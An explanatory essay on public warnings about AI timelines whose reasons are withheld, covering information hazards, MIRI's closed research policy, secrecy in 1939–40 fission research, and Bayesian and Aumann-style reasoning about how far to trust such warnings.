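# Withheld reasoning and unverifiable warnings in AI timeline debates

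## What is a warning with withheld reasons?

A warning with withheld reasons is a public claim that something dangerous is coming, made by a speaker who claims to have evidence but will not publish it. In debates about artificial intelligence, such warnings are mostly about timing. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

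Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a compact case in July 2019. An AI organization, which Taylor did not name, held a position with three steps:

1. AGI will probably arrive within 20 years.
2. Many of the reasons for thinking so are secret.
3. They are secret because people who learned them could build AGI sooner.

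A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", one "that can't be disproven". Taylor thought the colleague was probably right, partly because people who promise AGI soon find it easier to raise money. Much of the later argument about such warnings concerns whether the colleague's reply is fair. Calling the warning a lie accuses the speaker of dishonesty, but an outsider could think the organization wrong, even badly biased, without thinking it dishonest. Anyone can examine whether the warning can be disproven without knowing who made it.

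The forecast in the first step is vague. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over years, but "probably within 20 years", said in 2019, means only that more than half of the probability falls before the middle of 2039. A listener doesn't know whether "probably" means 55% or 95%, or whether the speaker would have found AGI in 2025 likely or absurd.

The third step relies on the idea of an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, because publishing an accurate sequence could help someone use the pathogen to kill people.

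The word "true" matters because Bostrom set aside the harms of false information. An organization that withholds its reasons on this ground implies that they are at least partly correct and would help someone build AGI. A wrong theory of how to build it would mostly waste a rival's time. A listener who accepts that the reasons are too dangerous to publish has therefore already accepted a good deal about how sound they are.

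### What a speaker can keep back

In the most thorough form of secrecy, people withhold their conclusion as well as their reasons, so the public receives no warning. In December 2025 MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started a discussion titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, about Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by people who worked closely with the funder. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality about it. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was risky.

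This fear fits what Bostrom's paper calls an idea hazard. A general idea can be enough for a capable developer to work out the rest, whereas the danger in a data hazard lies in specifics such as a blueprint. Bostrom added that merely showing that something is possible sometimes makes it likelier that someone will try to copy it. A credible statement that AGI is near could have a similar but weaker effect, since a forecast doesn't show that AGI is possible.

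Other speakers state their conclusion but withhold the probability. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that a prominent estimate put AGI too late, but gave no distribution of his own. He wrote that he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. Readers then try to infer the numbers from other statements. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* inferred a median of late 2028 from Yudkowsky's 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and his December 2022 remark that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky answered that his position on the estimate had been closer to "I don't know". Both readings are possible, and nobody can score a probability afterwards if it was never stated.

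A speaker can also publish a probability but withhold the argument, as the organization in Taylor's account did with "many" of its reasons. Yudkowsky's essay gives a small example of why a speaker might do this. He named mixture-of-experts, a technique that trains smaller networks in pieces and combines them, to illustrate that cheaper training methods would come along. He added that he did not expect much of it, and that he would not have called attention to it if he had thought it promising, because he did not want to shorten timelines. The technique was already public, so his concern was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, in which pointing to a known idea makes people more likely to use it.

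If an author follows this policy and leaves out every technique that looks promising, the published case for short timelines contains only examples the author considers weak. Readers who find that case unconvincing may be right about the text but wrong about the author's full reasons, and they have no way to tell. The author can also misjudge which techniques are promising. Mixture-of-experts, for example, has since become a common design for large language models.

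The gap is easier to describe when data is withheld. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the GPT-4 language model's capabilities and limitations but omits its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Outsiders could test the model but could not work out how much computing power it took to produce its abilities, which is one of the main inputs to a timeline.

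Finally, a company can withhold the AI system itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gathered insiders' warnings of this kind from more than two dozen sources. Their conclusion and some of their argument are public, but the system they are warning about remains inside the company.

### The grounds for keeping it back

Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers more than the threats to public safety it suggests. His catalogue includes the "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its position, and the "enemy hazard", with national security as the standard case. Bostrom also counts the risk to a criminal that the police might learn where he is. A company could therefore accurately describe its training method as hazardous and mean only that it would lose its lead. Only the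 narrower sense, harm to people at large, matters for judging a warning.

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* attributes its missing details to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, without indicating which details fall under which. If OpenAI is withholding a detail only because of competition, a university laboratory with nothing to sell could read it under a confidentiality agreement and do the company little harm. But if the detail is dangerous, the laboratory is one more place it can leak from. OpenAI planned to show further details to third parties who could advise on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness. That would help whichever reason applies, provided the third parties may report what they conclude.

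A promise of confidentiality is a separate reason for withholding, and it can outlast the concern that prompted it. The hosts of the 2018 talk worried about drawing people into AI. By December 2025 that worry had largely lapsed, because hardly anyone with money or ambition still needed to be told that AI was important. Yet the commenter who described the talk would not name the hosts or give specifics, because the event had been confidential. Non-disclosure agreements can have the same effect on a larger scale, since an employee who has signed one may see no danger in publishing and still be unable to speak. State secrecy is even stricter, because people who hold classified material generally have no power to release it, whatever they think of the risk.

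Sometimes the person giving the warning is not keeping a secret. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give probabilities mostly because he distrusted turning intuitions into numbers. In the same essay, he withheld promising techniques because he thought sharing them could be dangerous. These two problems need different remedies, because a trusted reviewer could read a hidden technical argument and report back, but could do little with an intuition that its owner has not managed to write down.

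| Ground | What stops the speaker | What might still help a listener |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A judgment that publication would hurt people at large | A reviewer whom both sides trust; time, if others publish the same idea first |
| Trade secret | The firm's wish to keep its lead | A reviewer with no competing product, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Employment contract | A promise to the employer | A waiver from the employer, or a law that protects disclosure |
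| State secrecy | The law | A reviewer with a security clearance; declassification |
| Unspoken intuition | Lack of words, or distrust of them | Patient questioning; the speaker's record on earlier forecasts |

Real cases don't always fit the table. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy, another commenter, who had worked at a research center it funded, remembered asking a member of the funder's staff about a belief and getting no answer. The staff member didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. This reason for silence, keeping other people's judgment independent, involved neither a hazard in the narrow sense nor a trade secret. The commenter found it frustrating, having argued that the grantees were opinionated enough already.

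Speakers can at least avoid adding to the confusion by saying which reason for withholding applies to what. MIRI did this once, in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, when a representative explained that its policy of keeping research closed by default was separate from its failure to publish exhaustive lists of outputs and spending. It didn't publish the lists because it wanted to stay flexible and try unusual projects without fully justifying each one. Donors who dislike that reason can argue with it.

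### Checking now and disproving later

The colleague was wrong that nobody could disprove the organization's claim, at least where the forecast is concerned. If July 2039 comes without AGI, the organization will have been wrong, or at least unlucky, since "probably" allows for a miss. The forecast is hard to check now, but that doesn't make it impossible to refute.

Waiting is a slow way to test a warning, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and a skeptic gives it 10%, with both chances spread evenly over the period. The forecaster then expects a 75% chance that AGI won't arrive in the first ten years, and the skeptic expects 95%. If it doesn't arrive in that time, a listener who began by giving the two equal credit should favor the skeptic by 95 to 75, which lowers the forecaster's share from 50% to about 44%. The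 listener has learned very little in half the period, and if the forecaster was right, there are ten fewer years left to prepare.

Forecasts of nearer events are more informative. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* includes several that could be checked within a few years. Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano 8%, to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this twice the probability Christiano had, so the result favors him by two to one. That is modest evidence, but more than the quiet decade provides. One commenter recalled that forecasters with strong general track records had predicted in 2022 that the largest training runs of 2024 would cost $35 million. The commenter saw this as one sign that the wider world had massively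 underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

A forecast with a date can still be impossible to check if its milestone is too vague. AGI may be harder to recognize than a medal or a dollar figure. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, an essay on AI forecasting, one reader expected people to disagree for years over whether AI had passed the point where it "could take over from humanity", much as they have disagreed for years over whether AGI already exists.

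Sharper definitions exist, but it can take a long time to find out whether a forecast that uses them was right. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate Yudkowsky attacked in 2021, defined "transformative AI" as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Economists could in principle measure that growth, but by the time it appeared in the statistics, it would probably be too late for a warning to be useful. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is the extreme case, because Caplan wins if people are alive on January 1, 2030, but nobody will be left to confirm the result if Yudkowsky is right. Public evidence can therefore only count against a warning of extinction, unless the warning also predicts something smaller that would happen first.

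The colleague's complaint has more force against the other two steps. If AGI had arrived in 2030, the organization's forecast would have come true, but so can a guess. Outsiders would still not know whether the organization's secret reasons were good, whether they would have helped anyone build AGI, or whether they existed. Whenever AGI arrives, someone has to see the reasons to answer those questions, and whether the organization should ever allow that depends on how much harm the reasons could do.

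## Why keep the reasons for an AI forecast secret?

The argument for keeping the reasons behind a forecast secret has four premises:

1. The reasons contain information that would speed up dangerous work.
2. Other people would not soon find that information themselves.
3. Some of the people who heard it would use it.
4. The harm would outweigh what everyone loses when outsiders cannot examine the forecast.

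The conclusion depends on all four. A listener can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and that some facts should stay secret, but doubt that a particular forecaster has good reason to keep quiet.

The argument for secrecy can weaken quickly when it depends on several uncertain steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster knows of a technique that would bring AGI a year closer if it works, and gives it a 20% chance of working. If it does work, there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have found it in time to matter, and then a 50% chance that some reader would act on it. Publishing the technique therefore has a 3% chance of bringing AGI a year closer, or an average of 11 days. If the forecaster were 80% sure that the technique would work, the average would be 44 days.

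In a discussion of Taylor's 2019 account, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo stressed the chance of being wrong. The more likely a secret idea is to be wrong, the less harm its release can do and the more valuable outside criticism becomes. Both are reasons against secrecy. Ngo thought forecasters should have plenty of doubt, because predicting the future is hard and he saw no compelling reason to think that safety researchers understood the route to human-level AI better than thoughtful machine-learning researchers did.

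This doesn't settle the matter, since even a small chance of hastening a catastrophe could outweigh the benefits of disclosure. An idea with the wrong details can also lead a capable reader in the right direction. But the 30% in the example is easy to overestimate. If a technique works, public results often already point to it, so good evidence for it is also a reason to expect others to find it. The laboratories best equipped to use the technique are probably also among the best equipped to discover it.

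### When the reason is a recipe

In the same discussion, Vaniver, a commenter who worked at MIRI but was writing in a personal capacity, defended keeping such reasons secret. Suppose someone thinks timelines are short because technologies X and Y might work well together. Giving that reason in public would also tell people what to combine, making it more likely that someone does and shortening the timeline further.

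Vaniver accepted that a forecaster who never mentions the idea of combining X and Y may not find out that other people have already tried it and failed. Vaniver suggested private discussion, which would reveal some of those failures, and wasn't sure that public discussion would do much better.

Many reasons for short timelines don't reveal how to build AI. For example, an engineer can't learn what to build next from the growth of computing power or from how long earlier technologies took to mature. Vaniver's argument supports withholding only the parts of a forecast that name a method, and Ngo suggested that forecasters could at least state how much of their view rests on those parts.

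Taylor replied to Vaniver that technical details of a dangerous technology may deserve secrecy, but strategy does not, including questions such as who is likely to build AGI, how soon, and what everyone else should do about it. Taylor argued that people who misunderstand their situation do stupid things, and that groups who cannot see one another's plans frighten each other into races. A speaker who wants the public to have worse beliefs about strategy therefore owes the public a good argument. Without one, the public has reason to suspect the speaker is working against its interests.

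Another commenter objected, giving the example of a hypothetical researcher, Alice, who has correct and specific reasons to think a topic is dangerous but cannot explain them without revealing the dangerous part. If outsiders treat her silence as a sign of dishonesty, they punish her for knowing something, and she may start to avoid research she might later have to justify. Taylor replied that Alice could still argue from historical or hypothetical cases, and that refusing to do even this would be absurd.

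A historical case is a good reply if Alice only wants to show that a topic can be dangerous, but it helps less if she wants to support a specific date. The case can show that some forecasts rest on a recipe, but not that Alice has one.

Ngo offered a precedent from AI itself. Around the turn of the century, people worried about AI could have kept quiet about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI might improve its own design and then use its greater ability to improve it again. Publishing the idea risked encouraging developers to try it, but Ngo thought publishing had clearly been right, and it's hard to see how a field devoted to the danger could have formed otherwise. However, recursive self-improvement was a broad idea without a working method, so the precedent supports openness about strategy much more than it supports publishing X and Y.

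### Would someone else find it anyway?

People who believe they hold a dangerous idea are often wrong about how original it is. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, described hearing many times about ideas said to be too dangerous to share. When Beren later learned what the ideas were, they had already been in the machine-learning literature for several years, with mixed results.

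Secrecy encourages this mistake. A literature search is tedious, and someone who doesn't plan to pursue an idea has little reason to do one. A search can also miss earlier attempts, because failures are hard to publish. What looks like a gap may be an obvious idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Beren also pointed out that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and that they get faster feedback from experiments, so a safety researcher is unlikely to have spotted something they all missed.

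Beren therefore proposed that people call an idea an information hazard only if they have strong empirical evidence that it works on real systems at scale and advances AI by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The idea must also be unknown to the field and have no use for safety. Beren agreed that somebody who really had found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep quiet.

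The evidence for this is one researcher's experience, and it is biased because Beren could judge only the ideas that people eventually shared. People with better ideas may have kept them secret.

A researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, objected to the requirement that an idea already work at scale. Early rockets would have lost to any airplane, and for a long time they wouldn't have flown at all, because nobody had invented the fuel. Similarly, one piece of a new approach to AI may do nothing impressive until the other pieces exist. When others will probably publish an idea before AGI arrives, the researcher's policy was to work on something else until they do. Secrecy achieves less when others are likely to rediscover the idea, though it also has smaller downsides.

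Readers of Beren's essay also argued about whether lone discoverers exist. One cited Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s with results that apparently nobody else was close to. Another replied that Shannon was among the first hundred or so people to face the problem of sending encrypted messages over noisy channels, and that someone else would soon have solved it. The first reader contrasted Shannon's work with the transistor, where several groups had been working on a problem they could all see. On that view, a secret lasts longest when other people haven't yet noticed the problem it solves.

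The history of the atomic bomb supports this. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) counted only two people who thought of a neutron chain reaction between 1933 and the end of 1938: the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and, independently, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union. In such a reaction, neutrons that strike atomic nuclei release more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus (fission). Within about a week, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each seen that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie for secrecy, but a bad cold delayed him.

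Other ideas about the bomb stayed rare even among experts who were looking for them. A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium heats up and flies apart before much of it has reacted. Ord found that the American program missed this for two years, until the British pointed it out, and that the Germans apparently never considered it. An AI forecaster can use this history as a rough guide to whether others have had the same idea. If the crucial clue appeared in a widely read paper last month, many people are probably thinking about it already.

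### Who would use it?

In *The true cost of fences*, an essay about sharing alignment ideas, a hypothetical researcher called Beth wants to discuss a risky insight because the conversation might help prevent a disaster. The essay advises against it because technical tricks serve any purpose equally well, and most of the people who might pick one up are careless or aren't working on alignment.

The alignment researcher who answered Beren noted, however, that people constantly announce what they think the next breakthrough will be, and nobody acts on it, even when they're right. It would be different if a famous scientist said the same thing in a keynote lecture, or if someone released working code. The danger of publishing a reason therefore depends partly on who publishes it. This is a difficulty for respected forecasters, because their reputation gives people reason to follow their hints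 as well as listen to their warnings.

Obscure authors can also underestimate the danger of their ideas. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium and asked whether he should withhold it. Turner thought the paper was probably too speculative to matter. According to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the physicists' attempts at censorship, Turner's idea of making plutonium in a reactor led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

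### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Szilard is the standard example of a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology and tried to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a 72-page study by Katja Grace of whether the story was true and held lessons for AI.

Szilard patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and one or two other countries, but this early effort failed. As Weart recounts, leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

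After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again at Columbia University. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi eventually agreed to delay the Columbia group's papers, and British and American physicists began to join the plan.

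Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to withhold its fission results. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributed the refusal to a letter that *Physical Review* had published before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart, drawing on interviews and private papers, gave a fuller explanation. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the group feared that rivals would publish first and that it would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. It also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. The request seemed to come only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and a letter from Fermi might have been more persuasive.

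Szilard failed to keep the central idea secret. The Paris group published in March and April 1939, and the April paper indicated that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On April 29 German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and an army project followed immediately.

Szilard had more success keeping a measurement secret. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi gave in after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side. In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded from their own measurement that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because their sample contained impurities. Weart dates their report to January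 20, 1941. The Germans turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. If they had seen Fermi's result, they would have had good reason to doubt their own.

This is the best evidence that silence can work, although its effect on the war is uncertain. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities in 1941, and the army may have rejected purer graphite because of its cost. The German project had other weaknesses too. For example, its scientists apparently did not think of fast neutrons.

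The graphite figure was easier to protect than the idea of a chain reaction because it was a precise result that was hard to measure correctly, and only a few people in one place knew it. That fits Taylor's distinction between technical details and strategy. Several physicists had worked out for themselves that a chain reaction might be possible, so no agreement could have kept the idea from them.

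Szilard kept his reasons from Germany, but he shared them with people who could act on them instead of asking Washington to take his warning on trust. In February 1940, frustrated that the American government was doing so little, he sent *Physical Review* a paper explaining how to produce a chain reaction with uranium and graphite. The editors held it until he was ready to release it. Meanwhile, he showed a copy to Albert Einstein, who used the prospect of publication to press the government for a decision.

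### What outsiders can infer from silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak published a paper in *Physical Review* showing that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books wrote that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists and then seemed to vanish from public view.

In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flyorov searched foreign physics journals for responses to the paper. He found none, and hardly anything else about fission from the leading American and British researchers. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

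Flyorov was right, though it's unclear how much effect the letter had. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb. The Soviet program lost priority after the German invasion of 1941 and regained moderate support only in 1943, when by Ord's count it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

American and British physicists had published steadily on fission and then suddenly stopped, so the gap in the journals pointed to the subject they were hiding. An organization that has never published its work leaves no such gap, and one that stops publishing everything at once reveals less than one that withholds only its most promising results.

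Vaniver raised a related problem with Taylor's proposal to discuss strategy openly while hiding technical details. A strategy can reveal the details behind it. If a group puts most of its effort into preventing engineered diseases, for instance, others can infer that it considers biology more dangerous than other sciences.

Vaniver's example was the Space Shuttle. The United States justified the Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were being rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy, Buran, to be ready when that use emerged. In Vaniver's telling there was no secret use. If there had been one, the Soviets might have worked it out by wondering what the Americans knew, even if they would never have thought of it unprompted.

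The organization in Taylor's account let its rivals know that the secret reasons for its forecast would help build AGI. Rivals who believed this had a reason to look for them. Publishing a forecast while withholding the reasons makes sense only if knowing that the reasons exist gives a rival little help in finding them. That may be true of a precise measurement such as Fermi's, but it is less likely to be true of two well-known technologies that happen to work well together.

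### MIRI's closed research

It is hard to judge in advance whether secrecy does more harm than good. MIRI tried it in November 2018, when Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no other AI research organization had gone so far. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step was useful if only because other researchers would learn what happened.

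The policy covered research results, not forecasts. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not claim to have secret evidence that AGI was near. The research aimed to clarify basic ideas such as "optimization" so that people could reason about controlling advanced AI without talking nonsense, which MIRI called "deconfusion".

Soares used two comparisons to explain why such work might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for a result, showing users how large the error could be. It's useful for safety and doesn't make computers any faster. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which its ideas would resemble, so it preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

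Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares reported that many of them flinched from new ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas might help someone build dangerous AI. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Soares did not want them to have "walls within their own heads". The only evidence was the researchers' own reports, but the benefit doesn't depend on the ideas being dangerous. Soares wrote that even when a fear turned out to be silly, it helped that researchers could tell their colleagues first and worry about publication later.

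The remaining reasons were about speed. MIRI thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else, and that writing them up and defending them took time from research. Its secrecy therefore didn't imply that all of its work was dangerous.

Soares also conceded that the danger mattered less if timelines were short. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence how anyone built it. Soares wasn't willing to rely on that, given the disagreement inside MIRI. But people who say AGI is very near have a weaker case for claiming that sharing their reasons would bring it nearer, unless they have found something that existing methods lack.

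Soares expected the policy to make hiring, fundraising and getting feedback harder but to speed up research overall. Bensinger shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong (*On MIRI's new research directions*, 2018), where reactions were mixed. One commenter was familiar with the problem of inhibited thinking from work on preventing biological attacks. Another, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI systems do, expected to waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. A third worried that students could no longer prepare for the field by reading MIRI's latest work.

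A closed organization also has to trust its own staff. Conjecture, an AI company that later adopted its own secrecy policy, calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. Conjecture therefore restricted its most sensitive projects to selected individuals, so even other employees could not criticize those projects.

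MIRI reported in December 2019 that the secret research was making steady progress, though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Progress had been too slow, and neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. MIRI still kept the secrecy policy, and most of its other research also remained closed by default.

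The project's failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails and nobody knows how an open version would have done. But outsiders who had seen the work might have been able to say whether the theory was flawed. By Ngo's reasoning, publishing also seems likely to have done little harm, since MIRI mostly feared what would happen if the research succeeded.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and it had found the public more receptive than expected. It set out to share its views widely and to secure an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

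## How far should a listener believe a conclusion without its reasons?

A listener who hears a warning without its reasons still learns that somebody chose to give it. How much this should change the listener's mind depends largely on how often people give such warnings when they are false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

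The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to AGI arriving within five years. An insider at an AI company then says there are secret reasons to expect it. The listener thinks an insider would say this with probability 0.6 if AGI will arrive in that time and 0.2 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The warning deserves attention, but AGI still probably won't arrive within five years.

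Now suppose that half of all insiders would make the announcement whether or not the claim is true, perhaps because everyone around them believes it or because they gain from it. The other half behave as before. The chance of hearing the announcement is then 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio falls to 4/3 and the listener's belief rises only from 10% to about 13%. A particular insider may be sincere and have excellent reasons, but the listener can't tell this insider from the others.

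Silence can also be evidence. With the original numbers, an insider who is free to speak stays silent with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so each silence halves the odds that the claim is true. If three insiders judge the claim independently and only one gives a warning, the listener should believe it with a probability just below 8%, lower than before anyone spoke. Readers of a newspaper that reports the warning but not the two silences would end up at 25%. Silence from an employee under a non-disclosure agreement is much weaker evidence, because that employee was not free to speak.

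Publishing the argument would allow a bigger change in either direction. Suppose the listener is at 25% when the insider publishes, and critics spend six months looking for mistakes. The argument has an 80% chance of surviving if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The listener should then move to 57% if the argument survives and to just under 8% if it fails. While the argument stays secret, the listener has to remain at 25% whether it is good or bad.

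### When two warnings count as one

If a second insider independently gives the same warning, the listener's confidence in the claim should rise from 25% to 50%. The warnings are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, the second insider would have been just as likely to speak had the first said nothing. If both are repeating what they heard at the same briefing, the second warning adds no evidence, and the listener should stay at 25%.

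In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave two examples of this mistake. If a guru's followers adopt all of the guru's opinions, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Hearing a rumor from a fourth person likewise adds no evidence if that person accepted it as uncritically as the first three.

If two insiders both refer to things they can't discuss, a listener can't tell whether they saw the same test result or different ones. Published reasons would help, because the listener could see when both relied on the same experiment.

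A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 economics paper, gives an example in which two people don't know whether they have the same evidence. A coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each gives a 90% chance that the coin favors heads. Pooling what they know would raise this to 99% if they saw different flips, but leave it at 90% if they saw the same one. Since Benjamin doesn't know which is true, he should move to about 94% when Abigail announces her 90%.

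The same method works for the two insiders. If the listener initially thinks they are equally likely to share a source or be independent, hearing from both should raise belief to about 31%, much closer to the 25% warranted by a shared source than the 50% warranted by independent ones. Insiders with a shared source always give matching warnings, while independent ones often don't, so hearing the warning twice raises the chance of a shared source from 50% to 77%. Many insiders giving the same warning for undisclosed reasons may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

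### Could people agree without exchanging reasons?

Besides making an announcement, an insider could state a probability, and a theorem suggests that this could largely substitute for giving reasons. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors (the probabilities they would assign before getting any private information), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

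The proof starts with the set of situations that are still possible given what Alice and Bob know in common. If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for the event is 70%, then it must be 70% in all of those situations, whatever private information she has in each. The probability of the event across the whole set is therefore 70%. By the same argument, Bob's probability must equal the probability across that set, so his is 70% too.

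Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Each person tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2 without having to describe their evidence. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson drew the general lesson that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

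*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, made the result look even more favorable to secrecy. The theorem holds even if neither person has any idea what kind of evidence the other has. Aaronson also proved that the number of messages they need depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know.

Aaronson's example shows how much deference this requires. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average. He might end up at 85% or 95% because of other things he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to compromise at 15%.

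Hardly anyone responds to a stranger's forecast like this, and the listener who moved from 10% to 25% didn't come close. That isn't unreasonable, because the theorem's assumptions rarely hold for public warnings. Both people must report their probabilities honestly and trust each other to have done so. They must share a prior, yet people argue about AI timelines partly because they start from different views about how technology develops. They must also reason correctly. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic bias. He also reported a suggestion from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

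Each person must have these virtues and also be sure that the other has them. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identified four assumptions of this kind that Aumann's proof uses without stating. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that they revise their beliefs only in response to truths. Lederman constructed cases in which people share a prior and learn only truths, but still disagree because these facts aren't common knowledge. A listener can therefore reasonably keep disagreeing with an insider who has made no mistake.

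A listener also can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence is behind it. In a variation on Aumann's example, neither person knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Someone who sees one head, three heads and one tail, or 67 heads in 100 tosses arrives at 2/3 in each case. A listener who has seen one tail and hears "2/3" should end up at 50% if the speaker saw one toss, 57% if the speaker saw four, and 66% if the speaker saw 100. Ideal reasoners would resolve this by exchanging revised probabilities until they agreed. A public warning is usually a single message, so an insider who can't give reasons could at least indicate how much evidence there is.

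### Two coins

Even a perfect exchange of probabilities can leave out most of what people know. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people with common priors and a finite range of possible information will eventually agree if they keep announcing their probabilities. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their information.

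Two people can share their conclusions and agree without learning what the other knows. Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin, look only at their own, and are asked how likely it is that the coins match. Alice has heads, but Bob's coin could equally well be heads or tails, so she says 50%. Bob reasons the same way and also says 50%. They would learn nothing by repeating these numbers, but if Alice said she had heads, Bob would know whether the coins match.

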